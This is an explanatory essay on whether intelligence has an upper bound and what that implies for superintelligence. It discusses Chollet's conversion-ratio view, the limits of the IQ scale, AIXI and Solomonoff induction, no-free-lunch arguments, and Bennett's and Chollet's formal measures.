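# Is intelligence unbounded, or an efficiency with a maximum? What each view implies for superintelligence

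## Two ideas of what it means to be more intelligent

People who write about the future of artificial intelligence often treat intelligence as an amount, and think a machine might one day have far more of it than any person. Others treat it as an efficiency, which can improve only up to a maximum. The difference matters for superintelligence, the usual name for a system that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. If humans are already close to the maximum in some ability, a machine has little room to exceed them at it.

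François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library and a well-known series of reasoning tests for machines, stated the second view in a March 2026 post on X, which Noah Smith quotes on his economics blog Noahpinion. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," Chollet wrote. He called it a misconception to see intelligence as "some kind of unbounded scalar stat, like height", and gave the example of people talking about a future AI with an IQ of 10,000.

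An unbounded scalar is a single number with no highest value. A conversion ratio is how much of one thing a system gets out of another. For Chollet, it is how much skill a system gets out of a given amount of experience and prior knowledge. The optimality bound is the best value this ratio can take.

Chollet compared gains in intelligence to making a ball rounder, where other people imagine making a tower taller. A tower can in principle always take another floor, but nothing is rounder than a perfect sphere. Geologists measure how close a grain of sand is to a sphere by its sphericity, which is the surface area of a sphere with the same volume as the grain, divided by the grain's own surface area. A cube scores 0.81, a regular solid with twenty triangular faces scores 0.94, and a sphere scores 1. Sanding down a cube can therefore raise its score by about a quarter at most, and sanding down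 the twenty-faced solid can raise its score by less than seven percent. A long needle has the same maximum but starts close to 0, so it has nearly the whole range left to gain.

Chollet thinks humans resemble the nearly round solid. He wrote that at some point the ball is "already pretty damn spherical" and any improvement is marginal, but he gave no figure for how round it is. A marginal gain in roundness can also make a large difference, depending on what the ball is used for. Smith's article mentions, for a different purpose, the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines. If such a mirror were enlarged to the size of Germany, it would have no bump higher than a millimetre. A slightly rougher mirror would be useless for chipmaking, even though it would look identical.

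### Three claims in one statement

Chollet added a follow-up, which Smith also quotes. He conceded that smart humans "aren't quite at the optimal bound yet on an individual level", and that machines will have many advantages besides intelligence, such as faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thought that people can get most of these too, through "externalized cognitive tools", meaning things like notebooks, databases and computers. The two posts together make three claims:

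1. A maximum exists. No system can exceed a certain efficiency in turning experience into skill.
2. Able humans are already near that maximum.
3. Machine advantages (such as speed, memory and perfect recall) are a separate matter from intelligence, and people can obtain most of them through tools.

Claim 1, that there is a best possible learner, is the easiest to accept, but very little follows from it. Roundness has a maximum too, and a needle is much further from it than a billiard ball is. To conclude that AI will not be much smarter than we are, one also needs claim 2, which is about how close humans are to the maximum, and no definition of intelligence can settle that.

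Even together, claims 1 and 2 leave a great deal open, because a limit on efficiency does not limit output when the input can grow. For example, the diesel engine of a large container ship turns about half of its fuel's energy into work, and a good car engine somewhat over a third. No engine can exceed 100%, so the ship's engine could never be even three times as efficient as the car's. Yet it is several hundred times as powerful, because it is enormous and burns far more fuel. Similarly, if a machine can take in a million times more experience than a person, or run as a million copies, it could far outperform people with a conversion ratio no better than theirs. To rule this out, Chollet needs claim 3, which is the claim his critics attack most. He would also have to extend it to cover copying, a machine advantage that he does not mention in his two posts.

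Smith agrees with most of Chollet's view. A year before his article on the posts, he suggested that humans may have approached the theoretical maximum in a few narrow areas, such as extracting patterns from sparse data and forming judgements from them. His example was the mathematician Terence Tao, who sounds superhuman when discussing mathematics but like a fairly smart ordinary man when discussing where to get lunch. Smith expected AI to surpass Tao at mathematics, but thought it might never be much better than a thoughtful person at choosing the restaurant. This is a limited form of claim 2 that covers only some tasks, and Smith offered it only as a possibility. He disagrees with Chollet on claim 3. He thinks that copying and the capacity to handle huge amounts of data could transform the economy even if no machine ever becomes much smarter than a single person.

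### Who says "thousands of times smarter"

Chollet names nobody in his post, but the figure of 10,000 matches a claim that Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has made for years. At a trade show in February 2017, Son said that computers would have an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years, against 100 for the average human (Fortune, 2017). According to Total Telecom (2017), he began with hardware, predicting that by 2018 a processor would have more transistors than the brain has neurons, which he estimated at 30 billion, and then moved on to IQ. As reported, he gave no reason why more transistors should mean a higher IQ.

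The figure later changed meaning. Fortune (2024) described Son as foreseeing machines 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person on the planet, and Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top ‘artificial super intelligence’ platform provider* (2025) reported that he had used the same factor in public appearances. This does not match the earlier version. An IQ of 10,000 is only a hundred times the average of 100, so by Son's own arithmetic a machine 10,000 times smarter than even an average person would need an IQ of a million. Neither number measures anything, but in *CEO Message*, his letter for SoftBank's annual report, Son (2026) made a claim that could turn out true or false, writing of an era when AI will "far surpass human intelligence".

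Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has put forward a more careful version, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it" (quoted in Brock, 2026, *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*). On this formula, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so if one unit of intelligence takes ten units of resources, two take a hundred and six take a million. This makes intelligence an unbounded scalar in the exact sense, because a logarithm has no highest value, although money and electricity would limit its growth fairly soon. Brock objects that Altman has assumed the scale. Before speaking of equal steps of intelligence, one has to show that intelligence comes in amounts, and Brock thinks that nobody has.

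### What an IQ measures

An IQ score is a place in a ranking. Test makers give the same questions to a reference sample of people, put the results in order, and convert each person's place in that order into a position on the bell curve. By convention the average is 100, and each standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average) is worth 15 points. For someone who sits *z* standard deviations above the average,

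IQ = 100 + 15*z*.

The bell curve then fixes how rare each score must be.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the average | People who score this high or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |
| 10,000 | 660 | 1 in a number about 94,600 digits long |

If someone could rank all of the world's people, a little over eight billion, the person at the top would have an IQ of about 195. A性 population would have to be about nine times larger to be expected to include one person with an IQ of 200. Real tests reach their limit at much lower scores, because their reference samples contain only a few thousand people, too few to check whether a score really picks out one person in a million. The formula still returns a number at 660 standard deviations, but no population exists in which anyone could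 hold that rank.

The IQ scale has no true zero either, so ratios between scores are meaningless. Brock points out that a person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person who scores 70, because nobody has defined what "twice as intelligent" means. He compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones can scratch others. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard as corundum. The Mohs scale orders minerals correctly, but its numbers do not show how much harder one mineral is than another.

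Chollet is right about the 10,000, and hardly anyone who has thought about IQ would disagree. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book that did much to spread the idea that machines might far surpass us. He argued that if we somehow learned a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. We would not even know that it had the general intelligence of an ordinary adult, since it might be a bundle of special tricks for answering test questions.

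But this is a defect in the scale, so we can't infer from it how able a machine could be. An AI that outdid every living person at every intellectual task would rank first on the IQ scale, with a score just above 195, whether its margin was tiny or unimaginably large. Similarly, the Mohs scale can't express that a material is ten times as hard as diamond, but that doesn't mean such a material can't exist.

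"Thousands of times" does make sense when the speaker names a quantity with a true zero, such as time taken or errors made. A machine that does a 40-hour week of human work in one minute is 2,400 times faster than the human. Some claims of this sort are already true, but they are claims about speed, so they fall under claim 3.

### Superintelligence without infinity

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition requires a large gap but doesn't specify whether intelligence has a maximum. Others who expect superintelligence have assumed that there is one. *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), by Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the dangers of AI, contrasts two pictures of the range of minds. In everyday life, the range seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. On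 the scale Yudkowsky thought relevant to AI, those two are almost at the same point and the chimpanzee is far away, because he was comparing brain designs, and any two humans have nearly the same design. He said that one needs this wider scale to talk about AI or about "theoretical optima of rationality". An optimum is a maximum, so Yudkowsky accepts something close to claim 1 and disagrees with Chollet about claim 2.

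The LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2025) left the question open in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*. He wrote that superintelligence might be bounded in its complexity and capability, or might scale until people cannot understand it. His example of the first possibility was chess, which programs play far better than any human, although a good player can still follow most of what they do. He suspected that the answer depends on the domain.

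Other critics reject the idea of a single number for intelligence, bounded or not. Togelius (2026), in *Complementary Intelligence*, calls talk of one-dimensional intelligence "actively harmful" for understanding people and machines, and prefers to ask how they differ in kind. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and argues that any reduction of this ability to one linear quantity is arbitrary.

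This objection applies to Chollet too. His ratio has a maximum, but it is still one number, and roundness is still one dimension. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, supports the objection with the "no free lunch" theorem from the mathematics of learning. Averaged over every possible problem, no learning method beats any other, so a method that does well on one class of problems must do worse on another. A learner can then be optimal only for some particular mix of problems. Towell grants that humans are close to the bound for problems like those our ancestors faced, which break down into a handful of parts, but holds that we are far from it where hundreds of variables interact at once. If Towell is right, claim 1 still holds, but with many separate maxima, and claim 2 might hold for some of them and fail badly for others. Smith's example of Tao and the restaurant suggests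 the same. Treating claim 2 as a separate question for each maximum seems the most sensible way to read it, and it means that one has to check the claim field by field.

### Skill, experience and prior knowledge

Checking it requires distinguishing a few terms that people often use interchangeably. Suppose Ana and Ben both learn gin rummy by playing against the same neighbour, and each ends up winning half the time. Skill is how well someone performs a particular task, so they are now equally skilled, even if Ana worked out the strategy while Ben memorised what to do with each hand.

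Ana reached that level after 20 games and Ben after 200. Sample efficiency is a measure of how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill, so Ana's was ten times Ben's. But Ana spent two hours thinking in each game, 40 hours in all, while Ben spent six minutes per game, 20 hours in all. If thinking time stands in for computation, Ben had twice Ana's compute efficiency, because he reached the same skill with half the computation.

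If Ana grew up in a family that played other kinds of rummy every Sunday, and Ben had never held a hand of cards, it is no longer obvious that she is the better learner. A learner's priors are what it knows or assumes before any experience of the task, and Ana's priors meant she had less to learn. Chollet's conversion ratio has to allow for this. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper behind his posts, he gave a formula that counts priors along with experience. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, defines intelligence more simply in *ARC-AGI Series* as how quickly one can learn new skills.

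As with Ana, a machine can become more efficient in one way by becoming less efficient in the other. *March 2026 News* (2026), the newsletter of the website Gwern.net, describes a contest called NanoGPT Slowrun, in which entrants train a small language model on a limited amount of text with no limit on computation. By March 2026, they had raised data efficiency 5.5-fold. Some of the gain came from going through the same text many times and combining several models, both of which took extra computation. The newsletter adds that language models could still become much more data-efficient.

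That result makes it harder to separate claims 2 and 3. Chollet counts processing speed among the advantages "besides intelligence". But if a learner can get more skill from the same experience by using more computation, then speed alone can give a machine a higher conversion ratio, which makes it more intelligent by Chollet's own definition.

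## The best possible agent in theory: AIXI

If extra computation can improve a learner's results, one way to look for the best possible learner is to assume unlimited computation and ask how well any learner could do. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took this approach in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined a score for intelligence that has a maximum and identified the theoretical agent that reaches it, AIXI, which Hutter had invented some years earlier. If there is a mathematical proof of claim 1, it should be in this work.

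### How the measure works

Legg and Hutter collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a program or a person. An environment is whatever the agent interacts with. It sends back observations and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. One of their examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. Each round, the player guesses how many heads will come up (none, one or two) and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

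The score adds up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its score.
- μ stands for each environment in turn. The sum includes every computable environment, meaning every one whose behaviour, or the odds of it, a computer program could work out.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A trillion random digits have high complexity.
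- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of environment μ. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count far more than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

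A toy version has three environments: the coin game, chess, and an alternation game in which the agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. The lengths are made up and far too short, to keep the arithmetic easy. One agent is a chess computer that plays chess perfectly but always guesses "no heads" in the coin game and never alternates. The other is a simple learner that picks up easy patterns but is hopeless at chess.

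| Environment | Length in bits | Weight | Chess computer's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Two coins | 3 | 1/8 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 6 | 1/64 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Score | | | 0.047 | 0.289 |

The simple learner scores six times as high. Legg and Hutter likewise rated the real chess computer Deep Blue very low in universal intelligence because it could do only one thing.

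The score can't exceed 1, because no reward exceeds 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. An environment's weight, 2^(−K), is the chance of producing its shortest program, which is K bits long, by tossing a coin for each bit. In the programming languages that Legg and Hutter use, no complete program is the beginning of another, so one series of tosses can't produce two of them, and the chances can't add up to more than 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that the score never quite reaches 0 or 1, because the computable environments include a "heaven" that gives full reward whatever the agent does and a "hell" that gives none.

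AIXI gets the highest score by choosing its actions with the same weights as Υ. It starts with every computable environment and its weight. After each observation, it raises the weights of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the rest. It then considers every possible course of action, averages the future reward of each over all the environments by their current weights, and takes the first step of the best one. Since Υ is the same weighted average measured from the start, no agent can score higher than AIXI.

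This is nearly true by definition, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from the equations for AIXI. Jan Leike calls the result "not surprising" in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The mathematics of how AIXI learns is more informative.

### Solomonoff induction and its error bound

AIXI predicts using Solomonoff induction, a method the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method considers every program that could have produced the data so far and combines their predictions, giving shorter programs more weight. Suppose the data are 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2k, where k is the position in the sequence, fits and predicts 10. But as Legg and Hutter point out, the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits just as well and predicts 58. If the program for the second formula is 20 bits longer than the program for the first, it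 gets about a millionth as much weight.

The method makes a limited number of mistakes, even if it goes on predicting forever. Suppose that the environment produces a fixed sequence of zeros and ones, and that the shortest program for the sequence is 1,000 bits long, about as much information as 125 letters of plain text. That program starts with a weight of 2^(−1000) and keeps it, because its predictions are always right. The method therefore gives the true sequence a probability of at least 2^(−1000), however long the sequence gets. This probability is the product of the probabilities that the method gave to each correct digit in turn. Whenever the method favours the wrong digit, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, so the product at least halves. More than 1,000 halvings would take the product below 2^(−1000), so the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes.

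*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) also bounds the sum of the probabilities that the method gives to wrong digits over the whole infinite sequence. This sum is at most K times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 693 for our 1,000 bits.

Solomonoff proved a similar result for environments with chance in them, where even a perfect predictor can give only the right odds. The error is now the difference between the predicted probability and the true one, and the expected sum of the squared errors is again at most about 693. (*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* has half this figure, about 347, because it counts the error on only one of the two digits.) For example, if the method predicts 60 percent where the truth is 50, it is off by 0.1 on each digit, and the two squared errors add up to 0.02. The expected number of predictions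 that far off is at most about 35,000, even if the method makes infinitely many.

A rival with the whole sequence built in would make no mistakes, so Solomonoff induction isn't the best method for every sequence. But no rival can get far ahead of it. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a critical overview of the theory, gives a proof that works for any such mixture of predictors. It uses log loss, which is one bit when a predictor gave the actual outcome a probability of one half, two bits for a quarter, and so on. A rival whose weight in the mixture is 2^(−1000) can never be more than 1,000 bits ahead, on any sequence of any length. For prediction, this is about as good a proof of claim 1 as one could hope for. Any further advantage has to come from prior knowledge, and the length of the rival's program limits how large that advantage can be.

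### No machine can run it

No computer, however powerful, can carry out Solomonoff induction, because the method needs K, the length of the shortest program, and no algorithm can find K in general. Sterkenburg also explains a deeper obstacle, which goes back to a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite of the digit it rates more likely. A computer can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor gets every digit wrong, even though a program that prints the sequence would get every digit right. Every predictor that we could build therefore misses some computable pattern, and Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

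Leike and Hutter show that a computable agent can still come as close as one likes to AIXI's score, the maximum on the Legg-Hutter scale, by storing a table of AIXI's first moves. Their version of the measure gives later rewards less and less weight, so a long enough table captures almost all of the score. But there is no general way to compute such a table, and it would be absurdly large. The scale therefore has a maximum that no machine can reach, and for any machine a better one is possible.

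Even if K were computable, the method would be hopeless in practice. Running every program of up to 1,000 bits once would take about 2 × 10^301 runs, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. The theory limits how much a learner can get out of data, but it doesn't include how much computing the learner needs to reach that limit.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their measure. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. They added that their measure does test how quickly an agent learns from past data. In that respect it resembles Chollet's ratio, but it doesn't support his separation of intelligence from machine advantages. An agent with more computing power can consider more programs and look further ahead, which can bring it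 closer to AIXI even if it has seen the same data.

Real learners only approximate the ideal, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) works out how much this matters. Part of its purpose is to understand language models, whose training to predict the next word can be seen as a rough approximation of such a mixture. If a predictor is slightly worse than the ideal, averaged over all environments, the added error is also small on average. But in an environment that takes K bits to describe, the added error can grow in proportion to 2^K.

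Their proof uses rare openings. Imagine a predictor that copies the ideal one, except after a certain opening that has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. After that opening, it guesses at random for the next million steps. This adds at most one bit to its average loss, because the opening almost never occurs. But in a world that always starts with that opening, the predictor guesses at random a million times. Li and Teng think this helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks and badly on rare kinds of problem. Similarly, evolution and schooling might have brought people near the ideal on average, over the situations our ancestors usually met, and still left us very far from it in unusual ones.

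### Where humans might stand

Nobody has measured a person's Υ. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, but found it hard to know how they would do in complex ones, since much of the brain is specialised for processing input from our own senses. They wondered whether a human would score much higher than some learning algorithms. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a usable test. They described this as "not straightforward" because a computer can only approximate the score.

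Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asked what the maximum means for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better AI systems. At face value, he wrote, a maximum makes this impossible. In tic-tac-toe, for instance, a perfect strategy exists and is easy to learn, so nothing can play more intelligently, however fast it thinks. (Chess has a perfect strategy too, though no computer could find it by searching the whole game.)

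Hutter also showed that whether intelligence is unbounded depends partly on the scale we use. Take a score I between 0 and 1, and replace it with 1/(1 − I). A score of 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, and 0.999 becomes 1,000. The new scale has no upper limit, but it ranks the same agents in the same order. Hutter found the original scale more plausible, because an agent at 0.999 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at 0.99. That seems right for tic-tac-toe. But if the score were the share of flights that land safely, going from 0.99 to 0.999 would mean a tenth as many crashes, and the second scale would seem more appropriate.

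On claim 2, Hutter considered the possibility that people are already "near-optimal goal achievers". Behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to be sensible given the person's actual goals. If people are near-optimal, machines with enormous computing power but senses and limbs no better than ours would be more intelligent than us without being incomprehensible. Hutter doubted that people are near-optimal but couldn't rule it out. Dogs are more intelligent than worms, and humans are more intelligent than dogs, and the difference isn't just speed in either case. He saw no good argument that the series should stop near us. This is an extrapolation from a few species, and he offered it only as plausible, but Chollet gives no argument for the opposite view in his two posts.

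Hutter added that among agents close to the maximum, a tiny lead could decide which of them survives or holds power, much as a split second decides a winner-takes-all race. This point matters even if he was wrong about humans. He admitted that the analogy was weak, but the weights in the measure give a better reason to take the point seriously. In the toy example, an agent that played the two simple games perfectly and lost every game of chess would reach 95 percent of the highest possible score. The effect is far more extreme with realistic description lengths: if an environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, total success and total failure in it differ by less than 10^(−301) on the Υ scale. Our world is only one environment, and probably not a very simple one. Two agents could therefore have almost the same Υ even if one were far more capable in our world. If we knew only that an agent was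 close to the maximum, we would know very little about how much better it could do at the things we care about.

### The ranking depends on the prior

An environment's K is the length of a program, so it depends on the language the program is written in, which the theory calls the reference machine. The reference machine sets the weights, and the weights are the agent's prior. Suppose that in the toy example we switch to a language with the rules of chess built in, so that chess takes two bits and alternation takes six. The chess computer now scores 0.281 and the simple learner 0.102, which reverses their ranking even though both agents play exactly as before.

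Legg and Hutter knew about this, and expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. For pure prediction, the problem is limited because any general-purpose language can imitate another using a translation program. Changing the language therefore adds at most the length of that program to K, and only a fixed number to the possible mistakes.

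Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no such protection, because it has to act as well as predict. Their main example is the "dogmatic prior", which can be built for any computable policy, however silly. It uses a reference machine that gives a large weight to an environment that looks normal while the agent follows the policy, but sends the agent to "hell", where the reward is zero forever, the first time it deviates. An AIXI with this prior will follow the policy as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so. It never learns that the hell doesn't exist, because it would have to risk deviating to find out. For example, it might keep predicting only every third digit correctly, when tossing a coin would get half of them right.

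Suppose that we want AIXI to obey whenever it expects at least one percent of the maximum reward. The rigged machine can then run every program of the original machine with at most seven extra bits. Those seven bits are enough to ruin the agent, though they would hardly matter for prediction, where they allow at most seven more mistakes.

AIXI with a bad prior can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum on someone else's version of Υ, as Leike and Hutter showed. Conversely, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some version of Υ. They concluded that AIXI, which Hutter invented, is "a relative theory" of intelligence.

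Leike and Hutter consider the rigged machines unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. They describe an earlier attempt that looked for the machines other machines can imitate most easily, but it turned out to have no solution. Occam's razor doesn't identify a natural machine either, since what counts as simple depends on the language. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity contributes anything to the theory, because the guarantees come from giving every hypothesis some weight, regardless of which ones are called simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence.

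Another remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random, with likelier hypotheses picked more often, and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that does this will sooner or later test the threat of hell. But Leike and Hutter warn that exploring enough to guarantee long-run success means trying things the agent itself expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If the dangers are real, the agent is unlikely to survive long.

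Claim 1 still holds in a weaker form. Once we fix a prior, there is a best possible agent for it. Without a fixed prior, it makes no sense to ask how close humans are to the maximum.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet made a related argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", nine years before his posts. He argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and cited the same no-free-lunch theorem as Towell. Under that theorem, no method does better than chance on average over all possible problems.

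The theorem is easy to check in a small case. Suppose you have to guess the third of three coin tosses after seeing the first two, and all eight possible results are equally likely. If the first two tosses are heads, the third is as likely to be heads as tails, because both full results are equally likely. The same holds after any other start, so every rule for guessing is right exactly half the time, including "repeat the last toss", "do the opposite" and "always say tails". If all results of a thousand tosses are equally likely, the last toss is still as likely to be tails as heads, even after 999 heads in a row.

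Chollet inferred that intelligence only makes sense relative to a specific problem. In his view, an octopus is specialised in being an octopus, and a human in being human.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He accepted the theorem but denied that it matters, because not all sequences are equally likely in our world. After a million heads in a row, the next toss will almost certainly be heads. He also quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and said that citing it "to claim anything useful about the limits of AI" was "not a promising sign".

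Yudkowsky then argued that in a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others. His example was Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after four heads and no tails it gives heads 5/6. A specialist method might instead always give heads 73 percent. If the coin does land heads 73 percent of the time, the specialist is right from the start, but Laplace's rule will probably get near three quarters within a dozen tosses and to about 73 percent after a couple of hundred. If the coin lands heads 7 percent of the time, Laplace's rule learns that too, while the specialist stays at 73 percent. A human is more general still, and can spot that heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, where Laplace's rule only learns that a third of the tosses are heads. Solomonoff induction is more general than a human. At each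 step, the more general method does only slightly worse on the problems that the narrower one was made for.

Chollet had asked whether a newborn human brain would even learn to use an octopus's body. Yudkowsky gave a similar answer. People can walk on the Moon and fly aeroplanes, although none of our ancestors needed to. He granted that our motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, might not manage this, but he saw no reason to think that our motor cortex is the best one possible.

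Yudkowsky and Aaronson are right about the theorem. If it showed that machines can't be generally more intelligent than humans, it would also show that humans can't be generally more intelligent than worms. The theorem doesn't fit Chollet's later view either, because if every method has the same average score, no learner can be closer to an optimality bound than another. *Universal Intelligence* answers the objection as Yudkowsky does, by pointing out that the theorem requires all environments to have equal weight, whereas Υ weights them by simplicity.

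But Chollet was right that no learner can do without assumptions, and Yudkowsky passed over this a little too quickly. He wrote that the choice of universal computer has only a limited effect on how much evidence Solomonoff induction needs and how many mistakes it makes. This is true for prediction, but Leike and Hutter had proved two years earlier that the choice can determine how well an agent does when it has to act. The regularity of our world shows that a prior that expects patterns is better than one that expects noise, but it doesn't single out one correct prior, and a different prior can give a different best agent.

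### A bound that depends on the body

The AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett thinks that the dependence on a reference machine comes from a deeper mistake. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024), he calls this mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes's theory that the mind is a separate substance that steers the body. He argues that AI theorists treat a program as a mind that exists apart from its hardware. But what a program does depends on the machine that runs it, so it is meaningless to call a program intelligent on its own.

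Bennett's alternative starts from the whole physical system. Any such system has a finite number of states, so it has a finite vocabulary of facts it can register or bring about, which he calls an abstraction layer. A thermostat's layer contains little more than "too cold" and "heating on", while a phone's is far larger. A task is a set of situations together with the responses that count as correct.

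Within a given layer, Bennett measures intelligence by how few examples a system needs before it can handle new cases, which is close to sample efficiency. He argues that the best learner picks the "weakest" rule that fits its examples, meaning the one that leaves the most possibilities open. Suppose a new doorman has seen three guests with gold tickets let in, all on a Monday. "Gold ticket, let in" and "gold ticket, Monday, let in" both fit what he saw. The first is weaker because it sets fewer conditions, and it also works on Tuesday. Bennett proves that no other way of choosing rules is more sample-efficient if all tasks in the layer are equally likely. He defends this assumption by arguing that nature doesn't favor some goals over others. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet suggests the objection that the tasks we meet aren't a random sample of all possible tasks.

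Bennett's upper bound combines the best layer for a task with the weakest correct rule in that layer. No real system can reach it, because the best layer would have to include every fact about the environment, and we can build only finite systems. A very large vocabulary can also make a task too hard to compute. He adds that more intelligence isn't always useful, and would probably not improve a person's driving, for example. He therefore concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed.

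"More limited" is fair if the comparison is with AIXI, which nobody could build. The result ties the limit to a system's physical make-up and doesn't place it near human ability. Engineers can change a machine's make-up much more easily than we can change our own. A machine with more sensors and memory has a larger vocabulary, which can raise its bound until the computation becomes too hard.

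## Chollet's measure: skill gained from priors and experience

Chollet ties the best possible score to a choice of tasks, whereas Bennett ties it to a system's physical make-up. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to place every agent on one absolute scale because he still thinks, as he did in his 2017 essay, that human intelligence is specialised. He therefore measures intelligence only over a chosen range of tasks, and thinks tasks relevant to humans are the only range we can sensibly assess at present.

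Chollet wanted to measure how well a learner uses information. Skill alone doesn't show this, because a developer can write the skill into a program by hand or train the program on unlimited data. His formula therefore divides by what the learner knew beforehand and the information it got from practice.

### How the formula works

In Chollet's account, a learner practises a task and produces a "skill program", a fixed set of instructions for doing the task. A test then measures how well the program handles new situations without further learning. Chollet attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the learner. If an engineer writes a program that solves one kind of IQ question, Chollet thinks the only intelligence involved is the engineer's.

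The intelligence of a learner is

the average, over all tasks in the range, of ω × θ × [the sum, over every C, of p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures information by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. He defines the "solution" of a task as the shortest program that reaches the required skill.

- θ is the skill that the learner has to reach, and ω is how much we value reaching it.
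- C is a course of practice, which Chollet calls a curriculum, and p(C) is its probability. Only the courses that bring the learner up to θ count, so a learner that gets there four times out of five loses a fifth of its score.
- P stands for priors. It is the share of the solution that the learner already has at the start.
- E stands for experience. It is the relevant, new information that the learner receives during practice, divided by the length of the solution.
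- GD is the generalization difficulty. It is the share of the solution that is still missing if we put together the learner's starting knowledge and the simplest program that would have handled the practice perfectly.

Generalization difficulty, the least familiar of these, is high when the simplest rule that fits the practice examples is of little use in the test. Suppose a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if greater than 0". If the test point is −0.1 and the right answer is "true", that rule gives the wrong answer, while a learner that copied the label of the nearer practice point would get it right.

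A learner's experience, E, counts only the data it learns from, not all the data it receives. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps of a hundred-step course, the other ninety add nothing to its E. For a slow learner that needs every step, all hundred count.

We can try the formula on Ana and Ben, who learned gin rummy from the same neighbour and ended up equally good. Suppose the shortest program that plays at their level is 1,000 bits long.

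| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Known at the start | 400 bits (P = 0.4) | 100 bits (P = 0.1) |
| New, relevant information received | 600 bits (E = 0.6) | 1,400 bits (E = 1.4) |
| Missing from starting knowledge plus the simplest program for the practice games | 300 bits (GD = 0.3) | 600 bits (GD = 0.6) |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Ana learned everything the first time she saw it. Ben had 900 bits to learn, and he forgot 500 of them and had to learn them again. His score is still a third higher because Ana's GD is only half of his. Her family had taught her other kinds of rummy, so the new game required less generalization from her. If she had started with Ben's 100 bits and still learned everything the first time, her E would have been 0.9 and her score 0.6.

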